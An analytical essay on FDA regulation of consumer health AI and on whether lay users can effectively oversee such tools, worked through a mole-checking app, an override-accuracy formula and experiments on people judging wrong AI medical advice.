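Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle is not a device if it is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. A simple step counter is a clear example. Under its "general wellness" policy, FDA also does not focus its oversight on some low-risk products that measure the body.

FDA revised this policy on the same day as the decision-support guidance. Earlier versions dealt mainly with activity and lifestyle, according to the law firm AGG in *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, while the new one clarifies when wearable sensors can qualify. These sensors may measure blood glucose, according to *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (National Law Review, 2026). To qualify, a product must not be invasive or implanted, or pose a risk to the user's safety, says another firm, Hooper Lundy.

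Whether FDA regulates a product also depends on how the company markets it. Makary said that companies can avoid regulation if their products are "simply providing information" and they do not market them as medical-grade, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *FDA*. He said FDA does not want people to change their medicines because of an estimate. Yet a person who sees a high blood-pressure estimate on their wrist may worry or take an extra pill, however the product was advertised. The manufacturer of a heart-rhythm alert has to test whether lay people understand the output and know when to seek care, but a wellness product can go on sale without FDA checking either point.

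FDA assesses a product's device functions separately from its other functions, so a single watch can contain both kinds. The wearer might see a heart-rhythm alert that FDA has reviewed next to a blood-pressure estimate that it has not, with little to indicate the difference.

### Chatbots and generative AI

Health chatbots can also reach patients without review if their makers say they are not for diagnosis, as OpenAI does. The Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, argues in *AI in Medicine* that FDA leaves these chatbots unregulated despite a high risk of false negatives. It is most critical of ChatGPT Health, because most other health chatbots are tied to a regulated health care provider or insurer.

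A disclaimer probably should not be enough to keep software from being regulated as a device. Under both heart-rhythm rules, the software "is not intended to provide a diagnosis", but FDA regulates it because it provides information for identifying irregular rhythms. A chatbot that assesses a photograph of a mole and tells the user to see a doctor within a week is arguably giving a patient a recommendation, which FDA treats as a device function. The company's better argument is that its product is general-purpose and has no specific medical purpose, but this is harder to argue when the product has "Health" in its name.

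FDA has not yet settled its position on generative AI, which creates text, images or other content, for patients. On 18 August 2026, it released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The agency had not previously set out a comprehensive approach, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA asks for views on how to assess risk, how to evaluate devices before sale and monitor them afterwards, and on AI agents. The law firm Katten stresses that the paper is neither draft guidance nor policy, and a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it would inform future guidance.

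According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), FDA's paper proposes to assess risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business federation, supports the general idea. For lay users, much will depend on how FDA measures independence. A chatbot that only answers questions takes no action of its own, so it could be rated low on independence. But if its user cannot judge the answer, no one with relevant knowledge reviews it before the user acts.

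The comment period closed on 19 October, and FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Patients, companies and health care providers all submitted comments (Reuter (2026), *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Groups representing providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because, they argue, a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it (Vaidya (2026), *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). If makers are better equipped than doctors to evaluate these devices, there is little reason to expect patients to evaluate them.

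An FDA advisory panel has considered patients who use generative AI without a clinician. Its members discussed a hypothetical prescription device that would give therapy to people with major depression. RAPS reports that they hesitated to recommend it for higher-risk patients, including children, without a clinician's oversight. They were also concerned about selling a mental health chatbot over the counter as a treatment. The panel only advises FDA, but its members evidently did not regard the patient as a substitute for the clinician.

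### The mole app under US law

The mole app fails the first criterion for exemption because it analyses a medical image. FDA gives the very similar example of software that analyses a picture of a skin lesion to identify whether it is malignant or benign, which would be a device even if only dermatologists used it. FDA also counts software as a device if it ranks possible diagnoses by how an abnormality looks in an image, so an app that offers the user several possible matches, as Skinive's does, would be a device too. Removing the camera would not make the app exempt. If the man typed in a description of his mole and the app told him whether to see a doctor, it would still be advising a patient.

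The wellness policy is unlikely to cover an app whose stated purpose is to find signs of cancer, so the manufacturer would probably need to apply to FDA before selling it. The heart-rhythm rules do not apply to photographs of skin. Unless the app were substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, it would start in Class III, and FDA would have to decide whether special controls could justify a lower class.

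If FDA modelled those controls on the heart-rhythm rules, the manufacturer would have to show how well the app detects melanoma under realistic conditions, such as when the photograph is taken on a phone in poor bathroom light. It would also have to show that lay people understand the labels "suspicious" and "harmless" and know when to see a doctor, but not that they can spot a melanoma the app has labelled harmless.

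European law also requires an independent assessment of the app before sale. But the EU AI Act adds a requirement that natural persons be able to oversee the app while it is in use, and it doesn't make clear who they are when a patient uses the app alone. FDA's rules for over-the-counter heart-rhythm software contain no such requirement. Under those rules, the user is expected to understand the output and seek care when necessary, and the manufacturer is responsible for the output's accuracy. US law therefore requires less of the man with the mole, but it gives him no more help if the label is wrong.

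## What a person needs in order to oversee an AI system

The EU AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively, but it does not define effectiveness. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose a definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they identify four things a person needs to do that reliably: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. By their definition, an overseer is effective if and only if they have all four. Each is a matter of degree, so the same person may be effective enough for one product but not for another.

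### The four conditions

Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button offers only a "pseudo-option", but an option that is merely unattractive, such as halting a whole production line, still counts. The man with the mole has causal power because he can show the mole to a doctor even if it is labelled "harmless". But his power depends on the health service. If he cannot pay for an appointment, or the next one is five months away, disregarding the label is close to a pseudo-option.

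Epistemic access means "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". For an overseer, this includes what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would do. The knowledge need not be perfect, but the man does not know the most important thing, which is whether tonight's label is wrong. He does know something about the input, because he took the photograph himself and knows whether the light was poor or a hair lay across the mole. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) of the AI Act mentions understanding a system's output but not its input.

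Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and then follow through. An overseer may lack it because of exhaustion, drugs or a seizure, or because the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Fear can have the same effect. A man who is afraid that a mole is cancerous may resolve every morning to call the clinic and never do it, or he may photograph the mole again and again until an app labels it harmless. If he is anxious but still books the appointment, he has all the self-control he needs. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) draws on the medical ethicist Edmund Pellegrino, who held that illness compromises a patient's freedom and rationality. His point applies only in part here, because most users of a mole app are well.

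An overseer needs fitting intentions, meaning that he must want to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) stress in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that this takes lasting motivation, which long hours of monotonous monitoring can wear down. A home user may be better motivated than an employee, because he checks a mole only when it worries him and will suffer the consequences of a mistake himself. He therefore wants a correct answer, but he may also want a reassuring one, and the two wishes conflict when the app labels a bleeding mole harmless.

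Sterz and colleagues don't count competence as a fifth condition because they think it works through the other four. A competent overseer is more likely to gain the necessary knowledge and use their power well, and someone without competence is unlikely to be effective, if they can be at all. The man therefore mainly lacks epistemic access, which the competence duty in Article 26(2) is meant to secure in a clinic.

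Sterz and colleagues also use causal power, epistemic access and self-control to define moral responsibility. By this definition, the man is not morally responsible for missing a wrong label that he had no means of recognising, even if he was free to ignore it. He could still be responsible for disregarding advice that he understood, such as a warning to see a doctor about any mole that bleeds. Sterz and colleagues caution against reading the definition as an account of legal responsibility, which varies between areas of law and between countries.

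### When overriding makes the result more accurate

An overseer who can tell right outputs from wrong ones to some extent may still make the result worse. Consider a system with only two possible outputs, such as an app that labels every mole either "suspicious" or "harmless". Let *a* be the system's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right. Let *d* be the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrides, and *f* the share of right outputs that they override. With two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always produces the right one, and overriding a right output always produces the wrong one. The joint accuracy of system and overseer is therefore

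*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

where the first term counts the right outputs that the overseer leaves alone and the second counts the errors they correct. The overseer helps only if this sum is greater than *a*, which means that (1 − *a*)*d* must be greater than *af*. Rearranged, the condition is

*d*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that an output is right.

Suppose the app labels 100 of 120 moles correctly, an accuracy of 83.3%. It is right five times as often as it is wrong, so a user improves accuracy only if they are more than five times as likely to override a wrong label as a right one. Take a user who overrides 40% of wrong labels and 10% of right ones. They correct 8 of the 20 errors but spoil 10 of the 100 right labels. Accuracy falls to 81.7%, even though this user does far better than chance, being four times as likely to override a wrong label as a right one.

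The test becomes harder to pass as the system improves:

| Accuracy of the system | *d*/*f* must exceed | *f* must stay below this, even if the overseer catches every error |
|---|---|---|
| 83.3% | 5 | 20% |
| 95% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 1.0% |

If a system is 99% accurate, a person who wrongly rejects one in fifty of its correct outputs lowers the overall accuracy, even if they catch every error.

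The values of *d* and *f* depend on how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how much evidence they want before they override. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out signals from noise, separates these two factors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies the theory to AI-assisted decisions and treats the evidence threshold as a source of bias that overall performance can hide. Under the theory's standard assumptions, the user in the example, who overrides 40% of wrong labels and 10% of right ones, would be most accurate if they required much more evidence and overrode only about 15% of the wrong labels and 2% of the right ones. Their accuracy would rise to 84.2%, which is still less than one percentage point above the app alone. A user who cannot tell right labels from wrong ones at all has *d* equal to *f* at every threshold, and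 maximises accuracy by never overriding.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reach a similar result with a model in which people first form their own judgment and then accept or reject the AI's. If the AI is more accurate than the person, being generally willing to accept its advice can make up for being poor at telling good advice from bad. In one dataset, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting more of its advice. These results suggest that a user who cannot judge moles should trust the app, but they count every error as equally bad.

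### When one error is worse than the other

A missed melanoma is far worse than a needless visit to the doctor. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses skin photographs to show that a classifier that catches more cancers will typically also flag more harmless moles. The same is true of an overseer who becomes more cautious.

The override test can also include the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general rule for people who check AI-assisted work. The checker should override an output when the evidence of an error is stronger than the odds that the output is right multiplied by a ratio of stakes. That ratio is what the checker loses by changing a right output divided by what they gain by correcting a wrong one.

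For a "harmless" label, overriding means seeing a doctor. Suppose, for illustration, that one such label in 1,000 hides a melanoma and that catching it is worth 100 needless visits. For overriding to improve accuracy, *d*/*f* would have to exceed 999. Weighing the benefit of catching a melanoma against the burden of needless visits lowers that threshold to 999 divided by 100, or about 10. Bleeding would therefore justify a visit if it were more than ten times as common among missed melanomas as among harmless moles, even though any one bleeding mole would probably be harmless. If catching the melanoma were worth 2,000 visits, the threshold would fall to about 0.5. Taking every mole to the doctor gives a ratio of 1, so even that would be better than relying on the app.

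Overriding a "suspicious" label means staying at home, so a mistaken override risks a missed melanoma rather than a needless visit. Suppose the label's positive predictive value is 5%, so that 19 of every 20 moles it flags are harmless. A user who cared only about accuracy would ignore every alert. He would be right 95% of the time but would miss every melanoma the app had found. If a missed melanoma is again as bad as 100 needless visits, he should ignore an alert only on evidence that is more than five times as likely when the alert is false as when it is true. A dermatologist's all-clear from the week before might be strong enough, but his own impression that the mole looks fine would not be.

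Even without any skill at reading moles, a lay user can therefore do some good by overriding a "harmless" result readily and a "suspicious" one rarely. However, this policy leads to needless visits, which use up appointments that other patients need. The calculation also assumes that the doctor will recognise the melanoma.

### What lay users know that others do not

The number of needless visits worth accepting to catch one melanoma depends partly on the patient. A man whose sister died of melanoma may gladly accept a hundred, while a frail man of ninety may not want another biopsy whatever the app finds. Omeljančiuk and colleagues distinguish an accurate output from the right decision for a particular patient. Following Pellegrino, they separate what can be wrong and what can be done from what *should* be done, which depends on the patient's values and circumstances. They conclude that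 clinicians should keep control of medical AI and interpret its outputs in dialogue with patients. But clinicians need that dialogue because it is the patient who knows those values and circumstances.

Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that calculates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, which makes the result wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. They expect a doctor who knows about the refusal to correct for it, but the patient knew about it first. Such knowledge helps with the second task of oversight, deciding whether to act on an output, and the lay user may well be better placed than any expert to do that.

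Symptoms and medical history can also help users judge whether an output is correct, but how much they help varies between products. Automated insulin delivery for people with type 1 diabetes is well suited to lay oversight. A sensor measures glucose, an algorithm predicts how it will change, and a pump adjusts the background dose of insulin, often while the person sleeps. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) names the patient as the main real-time overseer, sometimes with help from a parent or a school nurse. The patient compares the device's recommendation with what they have eaten, how active they have been and whether they feel shaky or sweaty. If the recommendation doesn't fit, they can check the reading with a finger prick, change the dose or switch off the automation.

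According to Gaube and colleagues, a person can monitor an AI system only if the relevant information is available and the person notices it and interprets it correctly. Insulin users can often meet all three conditions. They get plenty of practice because they look at their readings several times an hour, and they can take a second measurement with a fingerstick. Clinicians and the manufacturer's engineers also review the data over longer periods and can adjust the settings. But patients may trust the device over their own symptoms, and alarms may tire them out.

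A lack of available information is often enough to stop the man with the mole from overseeing the system. He has no home test to compare with the label, and the absence of bleeding is weak evidence that the mole is harmless, because most of the melanomas he needs to catch may not bleed either.

A man who has used an app to check a mole can also ask for a second opinion. Berger and colleagues tested an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a second person decides when they disagree. Across ten datasets, this was between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice directly. Its success depended on how well people could judge the cases unaided. On a dataset of hotel reviews, where their unaided judgments were close to guessing, it did worse than some versions of AI advice with explanations. A dermatologist's opinion of the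 mole is therefore worth much more than an untrained relative's, and it may be more useful still if the man doesn't reveal the app's label until after the examination.

A chatbot is a more doubtful source of confirmation. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite research in which clinicians tended to uncritically accept an AI's agreement with their first assessment, leading to false confirmation in an estimated 5% to 30% of decisions. A worried man may be just as easily reassured when two programs give the result "harmless", even if both are wrong because they used the same blurred photograph.

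A user who seeks a second opinion lets someone else judge the output and only has to decide when to ask. The remaining task, stopping the system, requires almost none of this private knowledge, although insulin users who switch off the automation must be able to manage their doses by hand.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that weak human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green finds that most research contradicts the assumption behind all three approaches that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, then ask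 the same staff to check the predictions, which Green considers harder than making them.

His second criticism is that if oversight does not work, a policy requiring it makes a flawed system look safe and shifts the blame to the person using it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court still allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing if they used their own discretion, but this condition did not make the scores more accurate. In Detroit, officers arrested the wrong man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

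Green wants agencies to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable and to show evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would review this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. He argues that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that nobody trusts without frequent overrides.

He writes about government, where officials make decisions about other people, but his criticism partly applies to products for home use. A manufacturer could advertise a mole app as more reliable than the naked eye and, after a missed melanoma, point out that it had told users to see a doctor if in doubt. Unlike a Wisconsin defendant assessed with COMPAS, the home user chose the tool, but his consent does not help him catch its errors.

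Sterz and colleagues reply that it is too early to dismiss oversight because nobody has settled what makes it effective, and that people have caught automated errors in some settings. Green himself mentions child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong, and that 44% were still wrong when a human reviewer was involved.

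The override test helps explain both sides of this dispute. If only 7% of a system's accusations are right, the odds that any one of them is right are about 0.08 to 1, and almost any reviewer will improve on the system. Green can answer that Michigan should never have used it. But if a system is good enough to deserve approval, few reviewers can make it more accurate. A cautious user's overrides can still be worthwhile for catching rare but very harmful errors, such as the melanomas that a good app misses. A regulator can encourage such overrides without counting on them when deciding whether the app is accurate enough to sell.

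### The roles a human can serve

Green judges oversight mainly by whether people catch errors. Crootof and colleagues observe that lawmakers may have other reasons for putting a human "in the loop", by which they mean involving someone in a particular algorithmic decision. They identify nine roles:

- corrective: improving the system's decisions, by fixing factual errors, fitting a decision to unusual circumstances or countering bias;
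- resilience: acting as a backstop when the system breaks down;
- justificatory: giving reasons for a decision;
- dignitary: protecting the dignity of the people it affects;
- accountability: being the person who answers for it;
- stand-in: showing that somebody has done something about the risks of automation;
- friction: slowing the system down;
- "warm body": keeping a human in a job;
- interface: linking the system to its users.

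The man with the mole can fill some of these roles well. Leaving the decision to him respects his right to make choices about his own body, and he can fit the app's advice to his circumstances. If the app stops working, he can go to a doctor. But he is badly suited to correcting factual errors, the role that matters most when the app misses a melanoma.

Crootof and colleagues warn of what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after an old habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a human to make up for an algorithm's weakness without asking whether the combination will work. Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers state which role they want the human to play and then regulate the whole system, including its design and the person's training and working conditions. They cite medical devices as one of the fields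 where regulators have done this with some success, and the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act as an example to avoid.

The accountability role is the most dangerous one for a lay user. Crootof and colleagues argue that a person can fairly be held accountable for a decision if they had the power, information, judgment and time to make it. A lay user has the power and usually the time, but not the information or the judgment. If others blame them anyway, they become what the researcher M. C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the people who built it. In 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. A new navigation system had let sailors transfer control of the steering without realising it, but the US Navy charged the captain with homicide.

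One objection to the list of roles is that lawmakers can excuse a human's failure to catch errors by saying that the human was there for the sake of dignity all along. Stating the role in advance, as Crootof and colleagues recommend, would make that excuse harder to use. Other work shifts attention away from the human in the loop. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies how human-in-the-loop arrangements fail, finds that the causes are often outside the human's control, and criticises UK and EU law for focusing on arrangements that may not achieve their aims. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability to the people who make an AI product's design choices.

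### Authority without competence

The man with the mole has authority over the app's advice, since he is free to ignore it, but he lacks the competence to judge it. Whether this counts as oversight depends on the definition. Sterz and colleagues define oversight broadly, as the supervision of a system by at least one person who typically has the authority to influence it. He arguably meets that definition by reading each label and deciding what to do about it, but without epistemic access his oversight is not effective.

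Gaube and colleagues set a stricter standard. They define oversight as a deliberate activity, so someone must assign a person the role and train them for it. A man who is the overseer only because he is alone with his phone does not qualify. Naming him in the terms of use would not be enough either, because giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm creates only an "illusion of human control". The insulin user, who has had training and has support from clinicians, does qualify, so the standard does not exclude all lay people.

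Green argues that reviewers who have authority but lack competence provide oversight in name only. The policies he surveyed that call for "meaningful" oversight expect reviewers to have both, but he doubts that even this is enough without evidence that reviewers catch errors in practice. For Crootof and colleagues, what an overseer needs depends on the role. Authority alone is enough if the aim is to respect the user's dignity or slow down a hasty decision, but the user also needs competence if the law relies on him to notice that a mole labelled "harmless" is a melanoma.

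## Experiments on whether lay people notice wrong AI health advice

The direct way to test whether lay people can oversee a health AI is to show them right and wrong outputs and count how often they reject each. FDA's usability tests for heart-rhythm software do not do this. Several experiments come closer, using photographs of moles, conversations with chatbots and written medical answers. Participants reject wrong advice somewhat more often than right advice, but the difference is too small for their rejections to make a good system more accurate.

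### Moles, with an AI that was right ten times in twelve

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the case of the man with the mole. In it, 623 people without medical training were asked to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. *Nature Medicine* published the final article on 4 August 2026 under a different title, but the detailed figures come from the preprint. The two most important figures also appear, rounded to 13% and 21%, in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published article by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

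Each participant judged 12 images from a pool of 82. Half the images showed melanomas and half showed harmless moles, with light and dark skin equally represented. The researchers picked each participant's images so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two, which is close to its normal accuracy. In one version of the experiment, participants judged each image alone and then again after seeing the AI's label. Some saw only the label and the AI's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the regions that had influenced the label, a set of similar images with the same label, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images.

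Participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI's help, but they would have scored 83.3% by copying every AI label.

Most of the gain came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Since half the images were melanomas, this implies a gain of only about one point on those, so the AI helped participants avoid many false alarms but hardly helped them find cancers.

The type of explanation made a difference, as these changes in accuracy (in percentage points) show:

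| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Gains and losses both increase down the table because people followed the AI more often when its explanation was more persuasive, whether or not the AI was right. They still did better overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the senior researchers, told MIT News that a wrong model hurts people's performance more than a right one helps, and that the team had simply managed to train very good models (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*).

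If the changes in the table stayed the same for less accurate systems, written explanations would raise overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 61% of the time. They would lead to higher overall accuracy than the bare label whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A manufacturer that measured only average accuracy would therefore choose the written explanation, although it leaves users worst at catching errors.

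The evidence that written explanations do more harm than bare labels is weaker than the gap between 21.1 and 14.6 suggests. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Xu and colleagues estimated the difference at 4.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). They also acknowledge that their prompt to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. There is much less doubt that wrong labels of every kind misled people.

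In one of the study's examples, the AI labelled an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the explanation given was that one half did not match the other. A lay person who checks the photograph will find some asymmetry and take it as confirmation, but a dermatologist knows that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. GPT-4V rarely invented features, but it often cited warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see. When the AI was wrong, written explanations also made participants' confidence a poorer guide to their accuracy.

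### How many of the errors people caught

Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they gave the wrong answer both times the AI was wrong. These participants had been right 65.8% of the time before seeing any labels, compared with 72.5% for other participants. The researchers conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead.

That conclusion is plausible, but the measure is rough. Each person saw only two wrong labels, so someone who guessed at random on those two images would count as deferential one time in four. Part of the gap also comes from how the groups were defined, because a person who misjudges those two images unaided starts with a lower score and is more likely to be placed in the deferential group.

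The same figures allow an estimate of how well lay people filtered the labels. Given the overall starting average of 69.7%, about two in five participants must have been deferential. The others caught one or both of the AI's errors, so participants as a whole rejected between 29% and 58% of wrong labels. To end up at 75.8%, they must also have rejected between 15% and 21% of right ones. They were therefore two to three times as likely to reject a wrong label as a right one. The override test requires a ratio above five for a system this accurate.

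### Whether medical training protects people

The researchers gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. The physicians had to name the skin condition in each photograph, with up to three suggestions, rather than choose between two answers. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. The physicians' first suggestion was correct 11.5% of the time without the AI, and their accuracy rose by 21.5 points with it. Wrong AI suggestions had almost no effect on their accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to expertise. Lead author Orson Xu told Columbia DBMI that an expert can check an explanation against existing knowledge, while a less experienced user may treat it as part of the evidence.

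The difference between physicians and lay people is probably smaller than these results suggest. The accuracy of physicians who are right 11.5% of the time can't drop much, and if a wrong suggestion leads them to replace one wrong diagnosis with another, their score stays the same. Lay participants started at about 70% on a two-way choice, so their accuracy could drop much more.

Only the comparison with medical students holds the task constant. The researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 students and found that the share who were deferential was an estimated 6.7 percentage points higher than among physicians (confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). Participants with less expertise in skin disease also deferred more. These results support the view that training helps, but the effect is modest, and even medical students know far more medicine than lay users do.

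Wrong AI advice can mislead even trained readers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Physicians kept it in only 35% of cases when they thought a cited source supported the model's wrong answer, compared with 92% when no source seemed to support it.

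Xu and colleagues also tested what happens when people see the AI's answer before forming their own, as people at home do unless they have already made up their minds. The share of lay participants who were deferential rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for other factors. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share rose by 19 points. Final accuracy was about the same in either order for both groups. The order may well matter, but these results are weaker than press accounts of the published article imply.

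### Conversations with a chatbot

A chatbot user has to describe the problem as well as judge the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested both steps with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined themselves as the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that influenced their choice.

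Three groups each used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

When given the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

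A relevant condition came up in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 94.9% when the models were tested alone. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. In seven of those, the user added symptoms later.

Two participants in the headache scenario, which described a bleed around the brain, sent GPT-4o very similar messages. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one wrote that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Both participants had read that the headache was sudden, but one evidently did not know that this mattered, and nothing in the reply showed that a crucial fact was missing. This is easier for the man with the mole, because the app needs only a clear photograph and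 asks about symptoms itself.

Even when a relevant condition came up, participants left it out of their final answers about half the time. These omissions are the experiment's closest measure of oversight. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions at the end, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have made 34.0% of their answers correct, so their own judgment added less than five percentage points.

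The average conversation contained 0.75 correct suggestions and 1.46 wrong ones. If every condition on the final lists came from the model, participants kept an average of 0.51 correct suggestions and 0.82 wrong ones. They would then have dropped 44% of wrong suggestions and 31% of correct ones, making them about 1.4 times as likely to drop a wrong suggestion as a correct one.

This measures filtering only approximately, because participants could also list conditions they had thought of themselves. The count of suggestions is also imperfect, because the researchers used GPT-4o to extract every condition in the models' replies, and these may have included some that a model mentioned only to rule out.

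The experiment does not show over-reliance. Participants failed partly because they told the models too little and partly because they did not take up good suggestions. Automation bias would have improved their scores, because they could list as many conditions as they liked without losing points for wrong ones. Anyone who copied down every condition the model mentioned would have named a relevant one in roughly two thirds of cases, about twice as often as participants did.

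A few participants supervised the chatbot quite well. In a scenario about kidney-stone pain, one steered Llama 3 back to the right answer after it misinterpreted the symptoms. Another appears to have held back some information to test the model's suggestions against it later. But two seem to have treated the model like a person when they decided, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

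### Judging a written answer

Some experiments ask people only to judge a finished answer, without a conversation. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap. A language model answered the same questions, and four physicians rated its answers for accuracy. The researchers classed 56% of these answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. Three experiments with a total of 300 participants then compared both kinds with the doctors' answers.

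In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were just as confident when they were wrong. However, a participant who could not tell who wrote an answer might still notice bad advice.

The second experiment comes closer to testing whether people notice errors. Participants who did not know the source rated how valid, trustworthy and complete the answers were. They gave accurate AI answers the highest ratings, but rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. They also said they were likely to follow the inaccurate answers, including potentially harmful advice and advice to see a doctor unnecessarily.

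One patient on the website had asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is a drainage tube. The AI's answer was that surgery might help, but that this was "not guaranteed". A reader without medical training has no reason to prefer the doctor's answer, and the AI's sounds more careful.

Two features of the experiment make the result less alarming than the paper's title. Doctors on the website often wrote hurriedly, and participants found their answers harder to understand, so some of the ratings may reflect the quality of the writing. An AI answer also counted as inaccurate if most of the four physicians were merely unsure about it, so some of the answers participants trusted may have been acceptable.

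Lay people did better in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), a survey of 115 people, most of them in Germany, the UK and Switzerland. Participants read 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about chest pain, a rash, a headache with visual disturbance, heartburn and a child's fever. Ten of the chatbot's answers were accurate and five were not. Participants disagreed that the advice was accurate in 58% of their responses to the inaccurate answers and 14% of their responses to the accurate ones.

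Only 11% of participants accepted the wrong advice about heartburn, but 36% accepted the wrong advice about a headache with visual disturbance, which can be a sign of something serious. Trust in the answers was not significantly associated with age, previous use of chatbots for medical advice, or confidence in understanding health information.

These results probably overstate how well lay users notice wrong health advice. Denecke and Gabarron used an AI tool to write deliberately inaccurate answers, which may be easier to spot than a good model's unintentional mistakes. The researchers also decided for themselves which answers were accurate, without a clinician's review. Every participant saw the exchanges in the same order, so some may have become more suspicious as they went along.

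### A trial that found a benefit

AI can help lay people even if they are poor at catching its errors. *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (Sayres and Liu, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Google in which 2,345 people imagined that they had the skin problem in a photograph. One group searched for information in their usual way. Another used a prototype that showed three to seven possible conditions with textbook pictures. A third used the same screen, but with conditions supplied by a panel of dermatologists to imitate an AI that makes no mistakes.

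People using the AI named the condition correctly in 23% of cases, compared with 8% in the group without it. Part of the gain came from people being more willing to guess, but even among those who guessed, about 37% were right with the AI and 20% without it. Knowing the name of a condition helps because people can look it up, and few people with red dots on their legs would think to search for "palpable purpura" on their own.

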